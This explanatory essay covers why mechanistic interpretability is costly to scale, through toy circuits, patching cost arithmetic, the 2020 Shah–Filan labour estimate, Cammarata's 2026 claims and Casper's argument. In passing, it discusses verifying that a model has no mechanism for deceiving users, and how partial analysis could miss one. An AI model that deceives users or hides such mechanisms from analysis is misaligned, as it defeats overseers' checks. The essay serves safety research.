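# Why mechanistic interpretability is costly to scale

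## What reverse-engineering a network involves, and what it costs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computation its internal parts carry out. Engineers write the procedure that trains a system such as a chatbot, but not the rules it ends up following, which are stored in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. The researcher Chris Olah compares the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses this comparison in defining the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the most ambitious aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (an informal program written for human readers).

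The best results so far concern narrow behaviours in small models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in the largest current systems. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) collects the main complaints about trying to close that gap. One is that interpreting a network that solves a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for the task by hand. Another is that the analysis takes too much computation on large models and a lot of manual work on any model. The third is that many algorithms can fit the same set of network parts, and many sets of parts can fit the same algorithm.

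### Weights, activations and algorithms

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with the input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A single backward pass works through the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate how much a slight change in each activation would change the output.

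The arithmetic comes in layers, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token starts with a list of numbers that the layers update. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. Neurons then transform what has arrived: in the simplest kind, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at its position and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Heads and neurons both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the total after layer *n* is

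total after layer *n* = starting list + (heads' output + neurons' output), summed over layers 1 to *n*.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this sum central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split the computation into contributions from separate parts.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a made-up circuit small enough to follow by hand. Adding invented numbers to it can illustrate the whole workflow. Suppose a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" has two layers, each with four attention heads and 100 neurons, for a total of 208 components. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of the next word. A neuron in the second layer receives 1 from that copy and 1 from the word "Peace", subtracts 1.5, and outputs the result, or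 zero if the result is negative. The score for "Prize" is twelve times the neuron's output. When both words are present, the neuron outputs 0.5 and the score is 6. If either word is missing, the score is 0.

An obvious algorithm for this is "if the previous word is 'Nobel' and the current word is 'Peace', predict 'Prize'". It matches the network's outputs, but so would many other procedures. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set a stricter standard for saying that a network carries out an algorithm. Steps of the algorithm must correspond to parts of the network, and the correspondence must survive interference with those parts. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, τ for the map from network states to algorithm states, and ω for the map from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The requirement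 is that

τ(Run(L after intervention *i*)) = Run(H after intervention ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* in an agreed set. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change first and running the algorithm. A network that had memorised "Nobel Peace" as a single unit would produce the same outputs and fail, since it would have no separate internal step for "the previous word is 'Nobel'".

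### Choosing a behaviour, a metric and the units

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that several earlier teams had followed. Researchers first pick a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it and choose a metric, which is a number for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. In the toy network, the metric is the score for "Prize". Researchers also need contrasting prompts on which the behaviour is absent, such as "Green River". This stage uses almost no computation, but it takes expert time because somebody has to find a behaviour with clear enough boundaries and then write prompts that vary only one thing.

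The choice of which prompts to contrast introduces ambiguity before any experiment has run. Contrasting "Nobel Peace" with "Nobel River" reveals only the parts that depend on "Peace". The head that copies "Nobel" does the same thing in both runs, so it looks irrelevant. The choice of metric also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared metrics and ways of corrupting the input on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could change the interpretability result.

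Researchers must then decide what counts as a part. Whole layers are few, so they are quick to search, but each does too much for a short description to cover. A single neuron may respond to both cats and cars, in Bereska and Gavves's example, so neurons can also be hard to describe, even though they seem like the natural unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads. Researchers would like to work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that the network represents in its activations, such as "the previous word was 'Nobel'".

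The leading explanation for the mismatch between neurons and features is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If each feature takes one of these nearly perpendicular directions, the features interfere slightly, but this does little harm as long as few are active at once. The "Prize" neuron might then also help represent something about French recipes, so its activation alone would not show which feature was present. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

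Before researchers can look for an explanation in terms of features, they usually have to train an auxiliary model. This is most often a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The standard approach requires a separate autoencoder for every layer under study, and Sharkey and colleagues note that each one typically has more parameters than the original model has at that layer.

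### Locating the circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. The main tool for finding one is activation patching, which means replacing an internal value with its value from another input and measuring how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes it as three forward passes. In the toy case, a researcher runs "Nobel Peace" and stores the activations, does the same with "Green River", then reruns one prompt with a single stored value from the other swapped in. The scores for "Prize" would be as follows.

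| Value replaced | "Nobel Peace" value put into the "Green River" run | "Green River" value put into the "Nobel Peace" run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list for the first word | 0 | 0 |
| Starting list for the second word | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the copying head | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the "Prize" neuron | 6 | 0 |
| Any of the other 206 components | 0 | 6 |

Removing a part (right-hand column) tests whether it is necessary, and this identifies the whole circuit. Restoring a part (middle column) tests whether it is sufficient by itself, and this identifies only the neuron, because the neuron needs both of its inputs and restoring one is not enough. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither direction of patching can replace the other. If the neuron needed only one of its two inputs, restoring either would bring "Prize" back, and removing either alone would do nothing.

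Researchers have found arrangements of this second sort in real networks, including backup heads that take over a job when an experimenter disables the head that normally does it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the original component appeared less than a third as important as it was. Patching components in pairs would reveal this, but 208 components form 21,528 pairs to test.

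Computation starts to matter during the search. Patching each of the 208 components once, on 100 pairs of prompts, takes 20,800 forward passes, plus the runs that supply the stored values. To find out which components feed which others, a researcher has to patch each connection separately. Every component can pass information to every later one, so the toy network has roughly 12,000 connections, and patching them all on the same prompts takes 1.2 million passes. A computer would finish these quickly for such a small network, but a larger model needs more passes, and each one takes more computation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) treats the computation needed for one intervention per connection as the obstacle to searching over large feature dictionaries.

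A faster method estimates the effect of every connection at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. This reduces the total for the toy network from 1.2 million passes to 300. The method assumes that the output responds linearly to each internal value. In the toy network, with "Nobel Peace" as input, each unit of signal from the copying head adds 12 points to the score, so the estimated loss from removing the signal is 12 points. The actual loss is 6, because the neuron's output cannot fall below zero. An error of that size would not hide the head's effect here, but errors can accumulate where many such parts interact, and checking the estimates requires the slower experiments.

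### Proposing an algorithm

A circuit is only a list of parts, so someone still has to explain what each part does and how they work together to carry out a procedure. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching search but left this interpretation to people. They described manual inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours.

Some researchers work in the other direction, writing down candidate algorithms first and then looking for parts of the network that match. Software can do the matching, but Sun and Toneva observe that proposing candidates remains ad hoc, and that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to formulate a plausible one.

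It is easy to find competing explanations for what part of a network does. The copying head in the toy network might copy the previous word, or it might copy "Nobel" from anywhere earlier in the text. Both explanations predict the same behavior on two-word prompts. Telling them apart requires a prompt like "Nobel wanted Peace", and a researcher has to think of the alternative before writing that prompt.

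Sun and Toneva built a cleaner demonstration around the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and compare it with the right answer and two that look for duplicates, and built each into a transformer. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with the same algorithm but different designs and weights. All 600 networks scored above 96 percent, so accuracy could not be used to tell which algorithm a network used. Comparing internal activations did separate the six groups, which is some evidence that examining a network's internals can help, but Sun and Toneva had built these networks by hand and already knew their algorithms.

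### Testing the proposal

The most common test of a circuit is faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit on its own reproduces what the whole network does. Researchers replace everything outside the circuit with values from the contrasting prompt, run the network and compute

faithfulness = (circuit's score − contrast score) / (whole network's score − contrast score).

The toy circuit's faithfulness is 6/6, or 100 percent. Suppose twenty other neurons each added 0.1 to the score for "Prize". The whole network would then score 8 and the circuit 6, so faithfulness would be 75 percent, and somebody would have to decide whether the explanation should cover the remaining 25 percent. This is closer to the usual case. Barez and colleagues say a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour.

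Measuring faithfulness checks whether researchers chose the right parts of the network, but not whether their proposed algorithm is correct. To test the algorithm, researchers make matching changes to a part of the network and to the corresponding step of the algorithm, then check that the two give the same output, following Geiger and colleagues' definition. For example, they might take the copying head's output from a run on "Nobel River", put it into a run on "Green Peace", and check that the network now predicts "Prize", as the algorithm does when its "previous word is 'Nobel'" step is switched to true. With 100 prompts, there are 9,900 such swaps for this one step.

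*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) outlines a ten-step audit of a patching result, in which the auditor reproduces some of the original patches and then tries other metrics, corruptions, random seeds and sets of prompts. Testing every combination of three options for each of those four would take 81 versions of the experiment. These choices can matter, since *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier findings that some circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Sharkey and colleagues say that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they attribute the shortage of validation partly to the time and mental labour it takes.

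Checking an explanation can take far less computation than finding it. In the toy network, a search over connections takes 1.2 million passes, while measuring the faithfulness of a proposed circuit takes about 100, plus the runs for comparison. But more computation of the same kind does not show whether the explanation is the *only* one that fits. For example, both readings of the copying head would pass all 9,900 swaps on two-word prompts. Sun and Toneva cite a recent result that neither starting from the circuit nor starting from the algorithm guarantees a unique answer.

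### One behaviour or the whole network

Explaining even a single behaviour can take different amounts of work, since some methods explain the output on one prompt and others look for a circuit that holds across a set of prompts for a task. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods explain the choice of one particular token, and that behaviour unfolding over a long answer is much harder to isolate.

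A complete account of the toy network would also have to cover the other 206 components, on every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word prompts such as "Nobel Peace". Researchers hope to find a compact algorithm that covers them all, rather than go through them one by one. They have managed this for small networks that do a single mathematical task. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues called it intractable for language models, which is why they and others turned to individual tasks. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe fine-grained analysis of the largest models as expensive and sometimes intractable.

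Building up an explanation of a network from partial ones is still laborious, because most search methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) calls circuit discovery "automated, but not amortised", and trained a software agent to do the searching. The agent found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and then, without a new search, for some it had not met in training. This reduces the work of finding each additional circuit, but it does not establish how many behaviours a large model has or how their circuits interact.

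A partial explanation is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to know why the toy network says "Prize" can stop at one head and one neuron. But a claim that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users is about the whole network. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, the analysis behind such a claim covers 30 percent of the computation, so the mechanism could be in the other 70 percent.

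## An image classifier studied for years: the labour estimate of 2020

A developer who could show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving or harming people would have good grounds for releasing it. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposed that developers work towards this by studying a trained network until they understood how it worked inside, judging whether it could cause human extinction and might try to, and deploying it only if they were satisfied. He wanted them to do this before deployment because a developer who waits for bad behaviour may see it too late. He also wanted the tools to use trusted algorithms, so a machine learning system could do the interpreting only if somebody had already made that system transparent and verified it.

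Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that more people should study the insides of networks. Shah could see uses for the results, such as showing convincingly that a small model had learned to deceive. But Shah thought that understanding a whole advanced system well enough to clear it for release would take far too much work. Shah also thought that anyone who has to decide whether an arbitrary finished network is deceptive has already lost, and that developers should design training so that deception is unlikely to arise.

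### What it cost to understand InceptionV1

Shah had one good case on which to base a labour estimate. InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, and a team around Chris Olah at OpenAI had spent several years reverse-engineering it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that its neurons seemed understandable and that the connections between them seemed to form meaningful algorithms. In one of their examples, a neuron that detects cars takes its input from neurons in the previous layer that detect windows and wheels. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part, so a person can read "windows above wheels" more or less directly from the weights.

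Shah guessed that the whole effort had taken about 10 person-years, or $2.5 million at $250,000 per person-year. By then, training a classifier on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50, so understanding the network had cost about 50,000 times as much as training one.

Shah then listed reasons the ratio might be too high and gave numbers for three of them. Shah did not multiply these numbers together, so the right-hand column below extends the original estimate.

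| Cost added to the training side | Shah's factor | Ratio that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50,000 |
| Pay of the researchers who build the model | at most 2 | 25,000 |
| Trial runs to tune the training settings | at most 2 | 12,500 |
| Collecting the data | perhaps 10 | 1,250 |

A fourth reason was that $50 is the price of a highly optimised training run. Shah gave no factor for this because he expected developers of expensive models to have already optimised their training.

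The factor of 2 for researchers' pay applies to future systems, where Shah expected computation to cost more than staff. It is much too small for InceptionV1. If two people on the same salary had spent a year designing the classifier, designing and training it would have cost about $500,000, and the ratio would be 5. The $2.5 million also paid for inventing the methods, while the $50 covers only repeating a known recipe, so 1,250 is a poor guide to what understanding a second classifier would cost. It is more useful as a rough warning about large models, where computation is a large part of the cost. For a $100 million training run, a ratio of 1,250 gives $125 billion, or 500,000 person-years of work. Filan conceded that even a ratio of 100 was probably somewhat too expensive.

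### How the cost grows with the size of the network

The ratio worsens for larger models if the effort to understand them grows faster than the cost of training them, and improves if it grows more slowly. In Shah's best case, the network divides neatly into modules, and a network twice as large takes twice the effort to understand. If training cost also doubles, the ratio stays the same. Shah thought it more likely that effort would grow faster than size, because people may fail to recognise the modules even when they exist. If effort grew with the square of the network's size and training cost grew in proportion to size, a network ten times larger would take 100 times the effort and ten times the training cost, so a ratio of 1,250 would become 12,500.

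Filan replied that training cost also grows faster than size. Each pass through a larger network takes more arithmetic, and a larger network probably needs more passes. To estimate by how much, he borrowed two results about language models. A model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, falls roughly as *C*^−0.05 when training cost *C* is the limit, and as *N*^−0.08 when the number of parameters *N* is the limit. (Parameters are the numbers set in training, mostly weights.) Setting the two equal, and leaving out constants, gives

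*C*^−0.05 = *N*^−0.08, so *C* = *N*^(0.08/0.05) = *N*^1.6.

Filan warned that it was not at all obvious one could equate them, though Shah found the answer reasonable. On this estimate, a model with ten times as many parameters costs about 40 times as much to train. If the effort of understanding it rises only tenfold, the ratio of that effort to training cost falls to a quarter of what it was. The ratio rises only if effort grows faster than *N*^1.6, where *N* is the number of parameters. Shah accepted that the ratio could fall this way but doubted it would.

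The cost of understanding a network can be enormous even if its ratio to the training cost falls as networks grow. If the ratio starts at 1,250 and effort grows in proportion to *N*, the ratio reaches 1 when the network is about 145,000 times larger. Understanding that network would cost 145,000 times $2.5 million, or about $360 billion, and training it would cost the same.

The two also differed over how to measure size. Filan had been counting neurons, but Shah thought parameters were a better measure because a neuron with more inputs should be harder to understand. If every neuron in a layer of 100 connects to every neuron in another layer of 100, there are 10,000 weights between them. Doubling both layers raises this to 40,000, which doubles the work of describing each neuron but quadruples the work of accounting for each weight.

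### Laptops, modules and accumulated lessons

Shah first illustrated the difficulty with a laptop. Engineers design laptops to be understandable, and people have written good teaching material about them, yet Shah, despite a lot of training in computer science, did not understand how one works at this level. Filan answered that no single person has to. Different people understand different subsystems, and the manufacturer understands the laptop well enough by combining their accounts. A network's developers could divide the work the same way.

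Another participant pointed out that engineers built up this understanding over years of research and development. Shah agreed that developers could do the same with networks if they built them from small modules and understood each one before adding the next, but expected such networks to lose out to ones trained all at once. A network trained all at once is more like a finished laptop given to engineers before anyone had built one. Shah suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable network in the usual way, work out what its modules do, and reuse them in a more capable one.

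Filan was researching how to make networks modular, and thought it was going reasonably well. He also expected later work to take less labour than the work on InceptionV1, because researchers had learned what to look for. Shah agreed that lessons would carry over, but thought other factors would increase the labour. Systems that surpass people may use concepts that people lack, he argued, and many will work on data such as DNA, which people can't take in at a glance the way they can a photograph. Filan thought specialists would understand their own data, and that planning was more likely than vision to follow a crisp mathematical procedure.

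Shah and Filan also disagreed about mistakes in the explanation. Any summary of a module leaves something out, and Shah worried that the omission could be the dangerous part. Filan proposed retraining the module to fit the summary better. Shah suspected that many modules have no accurate short summary, in which case retraining would not work very well. Neither had much evidence, and Filan considered it an open question whether the whole programme was feasible.

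### The same classifier in 2026

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on InceptionV1 with Olah, came back to it after moving to the startup Goodfire. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that the original team had misread some of its most influential evidence. The team had found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took the circuit as a sign of superposition. Cammarata says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from those dog neurons, as one would if the network were storing it there. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he attributes the cat-and-car neuron's response to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common.

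In the essay's main experiment, Cammarata trained the classifier again with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100 percent. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

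These are new networks, so labelling their neurons does not explain the old one. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy late layers, although Cammarata found that even the least legible neurons had taken on related functions rather than arbitrary ones. But the experiment supports one of Filan's hopes from 2020, that developers could make networks easier to understand with little or no loss of performance. The engineers who made these improvements were not trying to make the networks easier to understand.

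Cammarata then turned to language models. An automated project he had started at OpenAI, published in 2023, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job. Another 7 percent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

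The 90 percent depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor ignores. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated jobs, but closer inspection showed that it often fires just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. Cammarata calls the figure a rough guide and kept it in partly because early reviewers wanted a concrete number.

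### How other researchers received the essay

The essay attracted a lot of attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire were discussing an acquisition or partnership.

Several specialists were unimpressed by the essay. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations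 of neurons matter.

In November, Goodfire released a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks ("experts"). Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neurons on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the second model used them to simulate strong activations token by token, the simulated activations undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. These tests provide much better evidence than the essay's audit, because a description that merely sounds plausible would fail them. Yet a good description still misses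 over a quarter of the recoverable effect, even at the strong activations where descriptions work best.

Weak activations may matter more than they appear to. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small part of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of the influence to roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of activations, which may well include more than the handful of examples people usually inspect.

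Other work supports part of Cammarata's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, a researcher could read the neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder, but would still have to untangle the signals that pass between them.

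### From legible neurons to an algorithm

A neuron's label describes only part of an algorithm. In the toy network that completes "Nobel Peace", the label "fires on 'Nobel Peace'" is correct, but it leaves out the head that copies "Nobel" and the subtraction that keeps the neuron from firing unless both words are present. To recover the algorithm, a researcher has to know how the parts combine and check this by intervening on them. Tigges and colleagues do some of this work, tracing what drives each neuron and what uses its output. But labels alone are not enough to answer Stephen Casper's objection that finding a network's algorithm is as hard as writing one.

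The number of parts also matters. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The results for the four families of dense models, which use the whole network on every token, were as follows.

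| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

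An explanation of one token made of 286,000 labelled neurons would be of little use to people. The count may overstate the problem, since it covers everything the model needs to predict well, and the neurons were chosen by strength rather than relevance. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller.

The same figures bear on the scaling argument from 2020. In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which is better than Shah's best case if effort depends on the number of neurons. If effort depends on pairs of neurons, it would grow by 20.5 squared, or about 420-fold, for a 100-fold increase in parameters in Gemma 3. That is faster than linear growth but slower than the growth in training cost, which would rise about 1,600-fold by Filan's estimate. These estimates don't account for neurons in larger models being harder to describe.

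### What remains of the 2020 estimate

If Cammarata is right, Shah's $2.5 million estimate was high partly because the network was unusually messy and the tools were weak, so nobody should expect to pay that much again for each new model. Agents can now do much of the work of describing neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, according to inneratom-ai's figures. At a hypothetical price of $1 per description, labelling them all would cost $1.3 million, about half of Shah's estimate for one small classifier.

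Those neurons form almost 900 billion pairs, so checking the connection in each pair at the same price would cost almost $900 billion. Most pairs presumably do not matter, but researchers need a way to find the ones that do.

Automated labels do not meet Filan's standard either. He ruled out interpretation by unverified machine learning systems, which include both the agents that write the descriptions and the model that judges them. He also wanted to know what a network would do in situations its developers had never seen. testingthewaters (2026) responds to the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, noting that early research on transformer circuits similarly aimed to anticipate problems before they appear in use. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on existing text may fail on the unusual inputs where accuracy matters most.

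## The argument that recovering an algorithm is as hard as writing it

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, argued that mechanistic interpretability doesn't scale because it is hard to get from a network's parts to its algorithm. He made the argument in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of blog posts, and discussed it in an interview with Filan. The argument has five premises.

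1. To explain a network, researchers have to propose a program that it might be running and then test the proposal. Methods for testing are improving, but proposing is hard.
2. Proposing a program from a description of the task is program synthesis. Proposing one from examples of inputs and outputs is program induction. Proposing one from the network's weights is much like translation between programming languages.
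3. Synthesis, induction and translation are all very difficult, and methods for them scale badly to large problems.
4. Published successes in mechanistic interpretability avoided this difficulty, because they concerned tasks that a person could easily program by hand.
5. Nobody needs deep learning for a task like that, so the successes say little about the networks that do need explaining.

Casper concluded that AI safety researchers in this field should prioritise automating the proposals over everything else.

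The task of returning the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, can illustrate the terms. Program synthesis starts from that description and might produce "if *a* is greater than *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*". Program induction starts from examples, such as 3 and 5 giving 5, and 7 and 2 giving 7. The same program fits these examples, but so does "return *a* if it is above 4; otherwise return *b*", which gives the wrong answer for 6 and 9. Translation starts from something that already does the task in another language. This could be a network with a single neuron, which outputs *a* − *b* if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a final step that adds *b*. The translator has to recognise that

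*b* + max(0, *a* − *b*)

is always the larger number. Many researchers also use "program synthesis" for induction, since a set of examples is a kind of specification.

### How close the comparison is

One commenter on Casper's posts thought it far from obvious that interpretability requires synthesis, induction or translation. Casper offered an analogy and not a proof, but a simple argument supports him in the case of induction. Anyone who could turn trained networks into readable programs could also find programs from examples, by training a network on the examples and then interpreting it. So, if the left-hand side is the cost of the cheapest method,

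cost of induction ≤ cost of training + cost of interpretation.

If a network can learn a task easily, but finding a readable program for the task is hard by any method, then interpreting the network must be hard too. The argument does not establish how many tasks are like this, and it applies only to explanations that amount to a complete program.

Filan also doubted the comparison because someone interpreting a network has all its weights, and so in some sense knows exactly how it works, while someone writing a program from a specification has no such information. Casper agreed that having the description, the examples and the weights together helps in practice, but he knew of no theoretical reason why the proofs that these problems are hard would no longer apply.

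Filan also suggested that researchers could learn useful things without recovering a whole program. Type checkers, for example, catch certain mistakes in code, such as adding a number to a word, without working out everything the code does. Casper liked the idea of similar tools for networks, which might flag parts that deserve a closer look, but he could think of few existing examples.

Both of them related this to Rice's theorem. By this theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program has it. Tools that check something narrower can still work. The theorem is also less of an obstacle for a network of fixed size that takes inputs of limited length, because someone could in principle try every input, though the time needed would then be the problem.

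### Toy problems and human labour

Casper worried partly about how researchers had chosen their tasks. The papers he criticised did not explain the choice, so the researchers may have reported only the tasks on which their methods worked.

A commenter replied that solving toy problems has very often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper accepted this, but said that toy work should eventually lead to competitive tools. He said he had seen no clear trend toward this after six years of research on circuits.

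Another reason to think simple tasks matter is that a task too complicated to program as a whole can still have simple parts. Language models contain "induction heads", attention heads that help continue a repeated phrase by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it. Nobody could write a program by hand that predicts text as well as a modern language model, but a few lines of code can do this part of the job. Casper's fifth premise is therefore too strong. The important question is how much of a large network consists of parts this simple, which the toy studies don't show.

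Another commenter thought full automation was too strict a requirement, because human ideas are so useful, and proposed a combination of human labour and computation in which the labour grows more slowly than any power of the network's size, *N*. Suppose one person needs a week to explain a network with 1,000 parameters. The labour needed for a network with a billion parameters would then depend on the rate of growth as follows.

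| Labour grows in proportion to | Labour for a billion parameters | Meets the commenter's goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it stays constant) | 1 week | Yes |
| log *N* | 3 weeks | Yes |
| √*N* | 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years | No |
| *N* | 1 million weeks, or about 19,000 years | No |

The bottom row shows Shah's best case in 2020, in which a network twice as large takes twice the effort. Under the commenter's goal, people could still contribute the main ideas, but software would have to do nearly all the work on a large network, including most of the proposing. In practice this is close to what Casper wanted.

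### What coding models change

Casper's evidence that translation is hard included research from 2020 in which language models had limited success converting code between programming languages. That evidence is out of date, because language models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and anyone who can describe a task clearly can usually get a program for it within minutes. The third premise no longer holds for ordinary program synthesis from a description, at least for tasks of moderate size.

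Coding models' ability to write programs helps less with interpretability than it might seem to. For tasks such as recognising a dog in a photograph, nobody knows of a readable program that does nearly as well as a neural network, so a coding model has no known program to reproduce. Coding models also learned from an enormous amount of code that people wrote for others to read, and there is no comparable collection of trained networks paired with the programs they run.

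If a readable program for the task exists, a coding model can write it without examining the network, but that program may have nothing to do with how the network works.

### Writing a program and finding the one a network uses

A programmer can choose any method that gives the right answers, but a researcher interpreting a network has to find the method that network uses, including the reasons for its mistakes. With the weights, the researcher has extra evidence and can run the network on any input, read its activations and change them. But the weights also add a constraint, because they rule out most programs that do the task correctly.

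*AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes a 432-parameter network that takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. A programmer could write code to do this in a line or two. The network is right 95.3 percent of the time, so a correct program would disagree with it on the other 4.7 percent of inputs and could not explain those errors.

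ARC did explain some of the network's 16 neurons. Two of them hold values that always add up to the largest number so far. One holds the maximum up to the previous number, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. If the network reads 3, 5 and 4, the pair holds approximately 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0. Three more neurons use this pair to compute related quantities, such as how far the latest number falls below the maximum when one earlier number is left out.

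This is a clue to how a network could do the task, because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the new maximum. ARC's researchers used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in their own. In this case recovering an algorithm was harder than writing one, since they had written a program that does the task without finding the one the trained network uses.

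One of ARC's goals is to deduce the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, as precisely as researchers could by testing it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider this a major breakthrough for a network of this size, but generally thinks it easier than fully understanding the network. To judge full understanding, ARC counts, in bits, the surprising facts that the deduction relies on or leaves unexplained, and wants the total to be no higher than the amount of optimisation used to select the network. Many people might be satisfied with a looser explanation, and volunteers have since described more of the network's behaviour. Still, the largest network that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had only 32 parameters.

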